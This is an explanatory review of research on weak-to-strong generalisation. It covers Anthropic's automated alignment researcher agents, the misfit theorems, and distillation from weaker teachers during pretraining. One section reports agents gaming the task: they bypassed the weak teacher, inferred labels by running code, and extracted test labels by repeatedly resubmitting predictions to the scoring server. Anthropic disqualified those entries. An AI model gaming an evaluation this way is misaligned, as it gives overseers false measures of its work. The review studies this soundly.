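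Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels and fine-tuning only on its more confident ones. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent could run experiments, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

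Each agent also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, compared with more than four times for agents that had them.

The comparison with the human researchers is lopsided. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. At least one of the agents' discoveries was also very simple. It fine-tuned the student for two epochs, or passes through the data, on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. This reached 0.68, while the closely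 similar baseline of training on confident labels scored no more than 0.23. Such a large gain from such a small change is a reason to test the method on fresh data.

### How one of the discovered methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, reached 0.78, and they later tried this one on a production model. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer and estimates how strong that evidence is.

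The method starts with the large base model before any fine-tuning. The base model compares each pair of replies several times, using different wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. Each time, the method records how much more probable "A" is than "B" as the model's answer. The average gives a first estimate of which reply is better, and the spread shows how stable that estimate is.

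Next, the method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example. It has no correct answers to check against, so it finds the pattern of errors that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given the teacher's confidence, the base model's estimate, the stability of that estimate and whether the two models agree.

Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. Suppose the base model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. On examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better, so its choice is weak evidence. The weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so A still has a 73% chance of being better. If the teacher erred only 5% of the time, the weights would be 0.04 and 0.19, and B would have an 83% chance of being better.

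The student trains on these revised probabilities. Its predictions should now be better than the base model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's errors and revise the labels again. Training ends after two rounds, and the student then answers questions without these extra steps.

When the teacher seems unreliable, the student learns mostly from the large model's own first estimate. This is almost pure elicitation, and it can only work if the base model can already make a useful estimate.

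### Shortcuts and a test on other tasks

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without learning from a weak teacher. On a task of judging answers to maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents worked out the labels by running the code. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups were more often correct.

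Other shortcuts exploited the scoring server. Agents took the five test questions they were least sure about, changed their prediction on one at a time, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the PGR went up or down. In another case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next set. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

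Disqualifying them doesn't remove a more ordinary bias. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set was in effect a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is the best of many scored attempts, and some of it is probably due to luck or to fitting those particular questions.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on the maths and coding tasks, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code. The maths result is strong evidence that the better method's success wasn't just an accident of the chat data, although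 the models were the same throughout.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

EM Posterior's success did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The problem seems to have been the first step of the method. When Anthropic asked the base model to choose between two replies with a single letter, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason before choosing might have produced a clearer signal, but they had not tried this.

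According to the technical account by Wen and colleagues, the trial tested EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, not the method that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* treats the trial as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also says the company tried the agents' most effective method. The trial is a negative result for one good method under one way of asking for preferences. Nobody has reported whether the best method would work at the trial's scale.

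### When the weaker model designs the training

In a later Anthropic experiment, the weaker model had to work out how a stronger model should be trained, instead of labelling examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents could not copy their own answers into the training data or use a larger model to generate it. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

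In August 2026, Anthropic reported a version of this in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve a stronger one, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect score on the safety benchmarks. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best approach used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets.

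The 65% measures progress towards a perfect score, which even full training on correct answers might not reach, so it is not a PGR. It also comes from the best of more than 50 attempts, and Chen and colleagues warn that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates a method's quality.

Still, the result is impressive, and it suggests that a previous-generation model could be more useful for designing its successor's training than for supplying the labels. Sonnet 5 did not have to know the right answer to every example, because it could use the benchmarks to see which approaches worked. This method works only for behaviour that someone already knows how to measure.

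## Why can a student outperform the teacher it copies?

A student outperforms its teacher when something stops it from copying the teacher completely and the part it fails to copy is mostly error. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and enough capacity, the student would copy the teacher completely, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

Real students have limited data and extensive pretraining. Theories of weak-to-strong generalisation differ mainly over which of these matters more, and most are based on models far simpler than a language model.

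### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues found clear signs of copying when they trained students to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen every example once. Because every example was new, the student must have been learning to imitate the teacher, rather than overfitting in the ordinary way by memorising examples it had seen many times. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

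On the language tasks, using correct answers to stop training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. Using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop gained only about a third as much.

Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its student agrees with it on 80, they must share at least 10 wrong answers. The confidence loss, which lets a student keep its own answers when they differ from the teacher's, reduced agreement mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong.

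Yet larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting another model's errors when it has little fine-tuning data. If a teacher mislabels sarcastic film reviews, for example, a large model could match most of the teacher's labels by judging whether the reviewer liked the film. To match the rest, it would have to learn an extra rule that reverses its judgement for sarcastic reviews. In early experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

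### Making the right answer easier to find

If the labels mainly draw out information the student already represents, that information should be detectable in its activations. Burns and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe. They froze the student, recorded its final-layer activations for each question, and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from a weighted sum of those activations. A probe this simple can't do much computation of its own, so high accuracy means that the student already represents the answer in a form that is easy to read.

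They compared three cases, averaged over some of the language tasks:

| Training of the large model | Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the weak teacher's labels | Probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The model itself | 82% |

The 72% shows that pretraining had already made much of the answer easy to read, and the 82% is what the model could achieve with full training on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the weak teacher's labels raised the 72% to 78%, closing six of the ten points, even though some of those labels were wrong. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers after the same fine-tuning, so a student could represent the right answer better than its output suggested.

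This is good evidence for elicitation, although the comparison had no control for the effect of fine-tuning on the task's questions with uninformative labels. The probe also needs correct answers, so someone without them couldn't use this as a training method.

Prompting experiments support the same explanation. Burns and colleagues put five examples labelled by the weak teacher into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the teacher's labels. Five examples are enough to show the student which task to do, but far too few to convey the teacher's pattern of mistakes.

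### When disagreement is improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a student must outperform its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree, which is called the misfit.

In their set-up, the task is to predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The student's pretrained layers stay fixed and training adjusts only a final layer. The functions the student could compute with different final layers make up its class. The distance between two functions *f* and *g* is their average squared difference, *d*(*f*, *g*) = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²]. Let *w* be the teacher, *s* the trained student and *t* the truth. The theorem assumes that:

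1. The class contains *t*, so some final layer would give the right answer every time.
2. The class is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear final layers meet this condition.
3. Training finds the member of the class closest to the teacher.

Then

*d*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *d*(*w*, *t*) − *d*(*s*, *w*).

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

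We can picture the student's class as a tabletop and the teacher as a point above it. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the table, directly below the teacher. The truth is also on the table, so the student is closer to it than the teacher is. By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher's squared distance from the truth is the student's squared distance plus the square of the teacher's height above the table.

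The proof extends this to any convex class. Imagine moving the student a small fraction *u* of the way towards the truth, to *s* + *u*(*t* − *s*). This is a weighted average of *s* and *t*, so it is in the class, and it can't be closer to the teacher than *s* is. Expanding its squared distance from the teacher gives

*d*(*s*, *w*) + 2*u* E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] + *u*² *d*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *d*(*s*, *w*).

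Cancelling *d*(*s*, *w*), dividing by *u* and letting *u* shrink to zero leaves E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] ≥ 0. The teacher's error is therefore

*d*(*w*, *t*) = *d*(*s*, *t*) + *d*(*s*, *w*) + 2E[(*t* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)] ≥ *d*(*s*, *t*) + *d*(*s*, *w*),

which is the theorem rearranged.

### Where the theorem fails

The proof assumes nothing about the teacher, but it depends heavily on the student's class. Suppose the class does not contain the truth and, in the tabletop picture, the truth is in the air at the same height as the teacher. With the same teacher error of 0.30 and misfit of 0.08, the student's error is now 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, because the student has failed to copy something the teacher had right.

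Without convexity, the student can end up further from the truth than the teacher. Suppose the teacher always predicts 0, the truth is always 0.55, and the class contains only two functions, which always predict 0.55 and −0.28 respectively. Training selects the second because it is closer to the teacher. The teacher's squared error is about 0.30 and the misfit is about 0.08, but the student's squared error is 0.83², or about 0.69.

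A student can also be too flexible. If its function class contains the teacher, the closest member is the teacher itself, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) note in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. This is a serious limit for successive model generations, because a developer who fine-tunes all the parameters of a large successor probably gives it enough freedom to reproduce its predecessor. The theorem then explains little, and any gain has to come from the student's starting point or from stopping training before the student fully copies the teacher.

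Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and has a limited number of examples. This version adds correction terms that shrink slowly. One term grows with √ε, where ε is the error of the best student in the class. An error of 0.01 therefore contributes about 0.1 times some constant, which could easily exceed a misfit of 0.08. Making the sampling terms ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples.

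Even so, the gain and the misfit matched closely in most of the experiments, which covered artificial data, three sets of molecular measurements, essays by English learners, and French reviews of public services. For the text tasks, the students were small language models (110 million and 335 million parameters) with only the final layer trained. The match also held in three artificial cases where the class was not convex.

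### Choosing an answer instead of predicting a number

Language models assign probabilities to answers or tokens, so their error is not usually measured by squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to classification, using cross-entropy to measure the error and KL divergence to measure the misfit. Their extension requires training the student on KL(*p* ‖ *q*), where *p* is the student's distribution and *q* is the teacher's. The usual loss is the reverse, KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

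Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently reached a similar result and argue that the reverse loss suits a weak teacher better. The usual loss weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for ruling out any answer to which the teacher gives substantial probability. That is useful when a strong teacher's second choices are informative, but a weak teacher's second choices may just be mistakes. The reverse loss weights each answer by the student's probability, so it penalises the student less for ruling out an answer.

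Suppose a teacher gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20% as the capital of Australia, and the student gives them 99% and 1%. The usual loss is about 0.43 and the reverse loss about 0.18, so the reverse loss puts less pressure on the student to raise its probability for "Sydney". In most of the settings that Yao and colleagues tried, students trained with reverse losses did better.

The student's improvement over the teacher also has a proven upper limit, which is a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training reduces that disagreement, so a student trained long enough to match its teacher almost exactly has almost no room to improve on it.

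Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their theorem on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model teaching three larger ones. As the students got larger, their misfit (their disagreement with the teacher) rose and their test loss fell, as the theory predicts. But their gain over the teacher was consistently smaller than the misfit. This is probably because no student could represent the truth exactly, since even those trained on correct labels kept a sizeable loss. When the researchers used the best possible student's predictions in place of the truth, the gain and the misfit matched more closely. A developer who sees a successor disagree with its older teacher therefore shouldn't count all of that disagreement as progress.

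### Better features from pretraining

The misfit theorem takes the student's pretrained features as given. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much those features matter. They trained students from copies of two openly available language models that the developers had saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The teachers were models of about one billion parameters. The task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless.

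The students within each model family had the same architecture and number of parameters and differed only in how much pretraining they had received. Students from the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, failed to beat their teachers. Later ones succeeded, and performance then levelled off and fluctuated. This is the largest test of any of these theories on language models, and it is strong evidence that size alone isn't enough for a student to outperform its teacher.

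Yao and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a linear probe on a pretrained copy predicted the student's performance better than pretraining loss did. In one case, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance. But each student was itself a linear classifier on frozen activations, so some of this relationship follows from the design.

One mathematical model of why pretraining helps treats learning a task as finding one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, so the signal in each example is lost in noise, and the student fails even with correct labels. If pretraining has brought the student near the right direction, the teacher's labels pull it closer on average, until the teacher's systematic errors stop further progress. The proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6.1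 degrees of the right direction, depending on the kind of network, although simulations worked from as far away as 50 degrees. The proof also assumes that pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most, and that this direction is relevant to the task.

A larger model does not always have better features. When Charikar and colleagues gave their artificial models very little pretraining data, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one. The eight-layer network, trained on the two-layer network's labels, performed worse than its teacher.

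### Too little data to copy everything

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), gives an explanation that doesn't require the student to have any advantage. Its teacher and student are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy measurements of the truth, while the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on new inputs.

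Suppose both models have 1,000 parameters and the student receives 300 examples. Many settings of the parameters would fit those examples perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest parameters overall. That solution can vary in only 300 of the 1,000 directions, so the student copies only the part of the teacher that lies in those directions. If they contain most of the signal, the part it loses can be mostly noise.

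The student therefore needs enough examples to avoid losing too much of the signal, but not so many that it also copies the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated exactly which numbers of examples are useful for one family of data. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, these numbers can form a single range, form two separate ranges, or include every number below the number of parameters. When the student is larger than its teacher, the tighter limit, either its size or its supply of examples, determines how much of the teacher's error it filters out.

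*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student in linear regression can filter out random noise left over from the teacher's training. This filtering should help less with the teacher's consistent mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with a random first layer. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. This scaling depends on when training stops, and stopping at the wrong time can remove the improvement entirely.

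These results are for simple models, but experiments on language models give them some support. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues from 2025, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues also saw accuracy fall partway through training, which is consistent with this. But limited data alone doesn't explain why students with little pretraining fail, or why larger students copy fewer mistakes. Most plausibly, limited training leaves part of the teacher's behaviour uncopied, and good pretrained features make that part more likely to be error.

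### Drawing out one skill without losing the others

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to prove mathematically that weak labels can elicit a feature from pretraining. Their student is a two-layer network that has learned roughly where the relevant direction lies for each of several tasks, but not the exact direction for the task being taught. The teacher is a smaller network that specialises in that task.

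The student's prior knowledge greatly reduces the number of examples it needs. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to 100 of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, while any method without that knowledge needs at least about 10,000.

Awano and Suzuki also proved that the student keeps its features for other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning can destroy those that resemble the one being taught. The weak labels are not the only reason for this difference. Unlike the standard procedure, the weak-to-strong procedure also draws its inputs almost entirely from the part of the space that matters for the task and transforms the teacher's scores before using them.

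The proof also guarantees only that the student's error will fall to about the teacher's level. It explains how a student could learn a task quickly from a weak teacher and keep its other skills, but not why the student would become better than the teacher at that task. The experiments used only artificial data, so the probe and prompting results from Burns and colleagues remain the more direct evidence for elicitation in language models.

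### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a less accurate older model can be the better teacher, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. When the student trains a linear layer on fixed features, its error equals the error it would have even with correct labels plus the part of the teacher's error that its features can express.

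In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if, for instance, the student's unavoidable error is 2 and the teacher's error is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can't represent the larger teacher error, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger one. A more accurate teacher, with a total error of 3 that the student can represent in full, would leave the student with an error of 5, which is worse than the 3 it gets from the first of the less accurate teachers.

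The developer can't always tell from the models' predictions whether the student has improved on its teacher. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same inputs, teachers and trained students, in which only the correct answers differed. In the first, a teacher has an error of 3.25 and its student 4.25. In the second, the same teacher has an error of 11.25 and the student 8.25. The student drops the same part of the teacher's answer both times, but that part is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

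A small set of correct labels can be enough to choose among teachers. The number of labels needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. There are always fewer of these differences than teachers. Charikar and colleagues had earlier suggested training a student with each teacher, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error, and keeping the student with the lowest result. This rule, which also needs correct labels, picked the best of eight students on two of their three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best available was 3.8.

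Nobody has shown that Li and Cai's exact results hold for a language model when all its parameters are trained, because their proofs require a linear student. But their general point has some empirical support. They cite a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, which found that a student's gains depend on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the student's knowledge complements the teacher's. An older model from the same family may therefore be a worse teacher than its benchmark scores suggest, if its successor can easily represent the same mistakes. The safest test is to train a small trial student with each candidate teacher and score the students on questions with known answers.

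## Does a weaker teacher help when a larger model is pretrained?

A weaker teacher can help a larger model slightly during pretraining, mainly on text unlike its training data. The teacher can't be too much weaker than the student, and the student has to learn mostly from real text. Researchers have shown this only with small models, and in some cases the developer would gain more by skipping the teacher and training a little longer.

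Elicitation can't explain such gains, because a model starts pretraining with random parameters and has no knowledge to draw out. But the model also learns from the real text, so the teacher only needs to add something useful beyond what the text provides.

### Mixing real text with a teacher's probabilities

The most thorough test is by Lu and Liu, who trained their students on a weighted sum of two losses:

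*L* = (1 − *α*) · (−log *p*(*x*)) + *α* · KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The student's training loss combines the ordinary pretraining loss with the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution *q* and the student's distribution *p*. The loss-mixing coefficient *α* sets the balance between the two losses. When *α* is 0, the teacher has no influence, and when it is 1, the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, which is called pure distillation.

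Lu and Liu used the Llama 3 architecture in four sizes: 0.7B, 1.7B, 3.8B and 8.0B. They trained teachers of each size on 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 and 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which gave them 24 teachers. The main student was a 1.7B model trained on 50 billion tokens. They paired it with every teacher and tried six values of *α* (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0). They compared each student with a baseline model of the same size, trained on the same text in the same order with the same random seed but no teacher.

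They evaluated the students in three ways:

- **In-domain perplexity:** how well the student predicts unseen text from FineWeb-Edu.
- **Out-of-distribution perplexity:** how well it predicts text from 11 other collections, including computer code, court judgments, scientific papers and questions in several languages.
- **Downstream accuracy:** how often it answers correctly on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks.

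The results are percentage changes from the baseline, averaged over the collections or benchmarks. A positive number always means an improvement. Each result uses the *α* that worked best for that kind of evaluation.

### Results with weaker teachers

The table covers eight pairings in which the teacher was smaller than the student and trained on no more data. All the students trained on 50 billion tokens. Measured as parameters times tokens, the compute for a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens is about a quarter of that for the 1.7B student (0.7 × 30 = 21, against 1.7 × 50 = 85).

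| Student | Teacher (training tokens) | Student's compute ÷ teacher's | In-domain | Out-of-distribution | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.7B (50B) | 2.4 | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7B | 0.7B (30B) | 4.0 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B | 0.7B (10B) | 12.1 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 3.8B | 1.7B (50B) | 2.2 | −0.3% | +2.7% | +0.1% |
| 3.8B | 0.7B (50B) | 5.4 | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
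| 8.0B | 3.8B (50B) | 2.1 | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0B | 1.7B (50B) | 4.7 | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 8.0B | 0.7B (50B) | 11.4 | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

All of these teachers made the student worse at predicting the kind of text it trained on, but most made it better at predicting other kinds. Most changes in downstream accuracy were small.

The benefits also shrank as the compute gap widened. With a gap of 11 or 12 times, downstream accuracy fell in both cases. Real generations can be much further apart, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 were, and these experiments provide no evidence that a teacher would help across so large a gap.

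How much training the teacher has had also matters. A 1.7B teacher trained on only 10 billion tokens made the 1.7B student worse on all three measures, even though training the student took only five times as much compute. A 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved all three, by 0.9%, 4.4% and 1.5%. That teacher was smaller than its student, but training it took about 2.5 times as much compute.

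It also shows that a teacher can have strengths that one overall score doesn't reflect. The long-trained 0.7B teacher predicted FineWeb-Edu slightly worse than the baseline, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 12.2. But on XQuAD, a set of questions in 11 languages, its perplexity was 8.4 against the baseline's 12.1. The student also improved most on XQuAD, by 16%. An older model that scores lower overall could be useful in the same way if it was trained on more of some rare kind of text.

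### How reliable the gains are

The 1.3% rise in downstream accuracy with the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens is weak evidence that a weaker teacher helps. It is a relative change, averaged over benchmarks, and the student's plain average accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%.

Three benchmarks account for almost all of the 1.3%, and on all three the models were close to guessing. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.6% on CommonsenseQA (chance is 20%), from 32.9% to 34.9% on ANLI (chance is 33.3%), and from 25.4% to 26.5% on MMLU (chance is 25%). The changes on the other 12 benchmarks roughly cancel out. The student got worse on two benchmarks where the baseline was well above chance, falling from 62.8% to 60.7% on ARC-Easy and from 51.1% to 49.2% on HellaSwag.

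Random variation between training runs can produce differences of this size. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8B models on 50 billion tokens without a teacher, using different random seeds, and their average accuracies were 42.2% and 42.9%, a relative difference of 1.7%. Nearly every downstream gain in the table is smaller than that. Each distilled student shared its baseline's seed, which should remove some but probably not all of this noise.

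The out-of-distribution results are more convincing. At every size, two models trained with different seeds had almost the same average perplexity on the 11 outside collections, so the 8.0B student's 4.8% improvement is unlikely to be luck. Results on individual collections vary more.

Another concern is that Lu and Liu chose the best *α* separately for each kind of evaluation, using the same tests that they then reported, whereas a developer has to choose one *α* for the whole training run. In an appendix, Lu and Liu used the single value with the best average across all 27 tests for each teacher, and the main pattern held. The result for the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens didn't change, because 0.2 had been the best value on all three measures. The small in-domain gains were less robust. For the 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the 0.9% gain became a 0.3% loss.

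They also ran a larger test with *α* fixed at 0.2, which avoids picking the best value afterwards. The teacher, student and baseline all trained on 300 billion tokens. A 0.7B teacher changed the 1.7B student's results by −0.8%, +2.4% and +0.3%. With the same *α* and 50 billion tokens, the changes were −0.3%, +1.6% and +0.7%. So the out-of-distribution gain persisted with six times as much training data, but the downstream gain was negligible.

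Results were less encouraging in a small test with the Qwen3 architecture, where a 0.4B teacher worsened a 0.5B student's in-domain perplexity by 2.5% and improved the other two measures by only 0.2% and 0.1%.

### Why a weaker teacher needs less weight

A student trained on the mixed loss with unlimited data and capacity would learn a weighted average of the truth and the teacher. If *r* is the real distribution of next tokens, its predictions would be

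*p* = (1 − *α*) *r* + *α* *q*.

Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 95% of the time in real text, but a weak teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of only 60%. With *α* at 0.2, the student would learn to predict "Canberra" with probability 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. With *α* at 0.8, that would fall to 67%. The student takes on a fraction *α* of the teacher's error, so a high *α* does more harm when the teacher is worse.

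This also means that with unlimited data, the student does best without a teacher, unless the teacher is perfect. A teacher can help in practice because data are limited. Each passage of real text shows only one continuation, a noisy sample of what could have come next, while the teacher's probabilities summarise what it learned from many similar passages. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala et al., 2024) analyses this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Giving the teacher more weight makes the training signal less noisy but also biases the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

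The experiments fit this account. Under pure distillation, the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens worsened the 1.7B student's perplexity by 32% in-domain and 44% out-of-distribution, while an 8.0B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens improved it by 3.8% and 7.3%. For most of the weaker teachers, the best *α* was 0.2, the lowest value Lu and Liu tried, so an even lower *α* would probably shrink some of the in-domain losses in the table.

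Lu and Liu also looked at which tokens the student predicted better or worse. They counted a model as right about a token if that token was among its ten most likely predictions. The student's perplexity improved by 30–40% on the 2–5% of tokens that the teacher got right and the baseline got wrong, but worsened by 55–65% on the 2–4% that the baseline got right and the teacher got wrong. A lower *α* limits the worsening.

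These figures probably exaggerate the teacher's influence in both directions, because Lu and Liu sorted the tokens partly by whether the baseline got them right. Even without a teacher, any second model with somewhat different errors would tend to do better where the baseline failed and worse where it succeeded.

### Using the teacher only at the start

A developer can also limit a weak teacher's influence by dropping the teacher partway through training. Rawat and colleagues at Google tested this with a 1.5B-parameter teacher and a 2.8B-parameter student, both trained on 545 billion tokens.

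The teacher's probabilities had about two-thirds of the weight in training. When the teacher was kept throughout, the student averaged 44.4 on 28 benchmarks, compared with 47.3 for a model trained without a teacher. When the teacher was removed after the first 36,000 of 208,000 steps, the student averaged 47.9.

Their explanation is that neural networks learn easy patterns first, and a small model handles those reliably. On a news summarisation task, when the teacher's phase ended, the student was ahead of the baseline on easy examples but behind on medium and hard ones. By the end of training, it had caught up on the hard examples and was still ahead on the easy ones.

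In Lu and Liu's training curves, a higher *α* similarly made the loss fall faster at first with every teacher, but with weak teachers the student ended up with a higher loss. *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) had proposed changing the teacher's weight during training, because a larger student eventually overtakes its teacher. A constant low weight and a higher weight that ends early both address this problem, and it isn't clear which is better.

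Rawat and colleagues estimate that their method saved 28% of the training compute. The student passed the baseline's final average after 146,000 steps. Running the teacher added about an eighth to the compute for the first 36,000 steps, so the total was equivalent to 150,500 ordinary steps, compared with 208,000 for the baseline.

That saving depends on small differences. At 146,000 steps, nearly all of the student's lead over the finished baseline came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On the other 27 benchmarks, the student gained less than 0.2 points over the rest of training, so even a tiny advantage looks like a large saving in steps. Its final perplexity on unseen text was only about 0.5% lower than the baseline's.

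The results after fine-tuning are better evidence of a real benefit. After Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned both models on school maths problems, the student with the early teacher solved 34.9% of the test problems and the baseline solved 31.8%.

### An identical teacher also helps

A teacher can be useful without being stronger than its student. Lu and Liu used a 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens to teach a student of the same size on the same number of tokens, and the student improved by 1.0% in-domain, 3.5% out-of-distribution and 1.5% downstream. With 8.0B models, the gains were 0.8%, 7.1% and 3.1%.

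This effect has been known since at least 2018, when Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues published *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained students with exactly the same design as their teachers, and the students did significantly better than their teachers at both recognising images and modelling language.

One explanation is that separately trained models make partly different random errors, and learning from both the data and another model averages some of them out. Averaging the predictions of several models, called ensembling, has the same effect. The born-again method also averaged several generations of students, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that an ordinary ensemble of independently trained models did better on a standard image dataset. If reducing random error is the main benefit, repeated distillation seems to be an inefficient way to get it.

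In Lu and Liu's experiment, though, some of the gain from the identical teacher could come from differences in training data. Teacher and student were trained on text sampled from the same pool with different random seeds, so the teacher's text probably included pages that the student's didn't.

In a smaller experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited all their models to the same 200 million tokens of web text. A 300-million-parameter model could still teach a fresh copy of itself to reach a lower loss. Neither model had any other human-written text to learn from, so new information can't be the whole explanation for the improvement.

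Lu and Liu argue that distillation does more than regularise the student (discourage it from fitting its data too closely). Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. They calculate that it should help most on easy tokens, but distillation improved perplexity by at most about 1% on easy tokens and by 4–12% on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that distillation isn't just label smoothing. Distillation could still help by reducing noise in some other way, because a single real continuation is least informative where many are possible.

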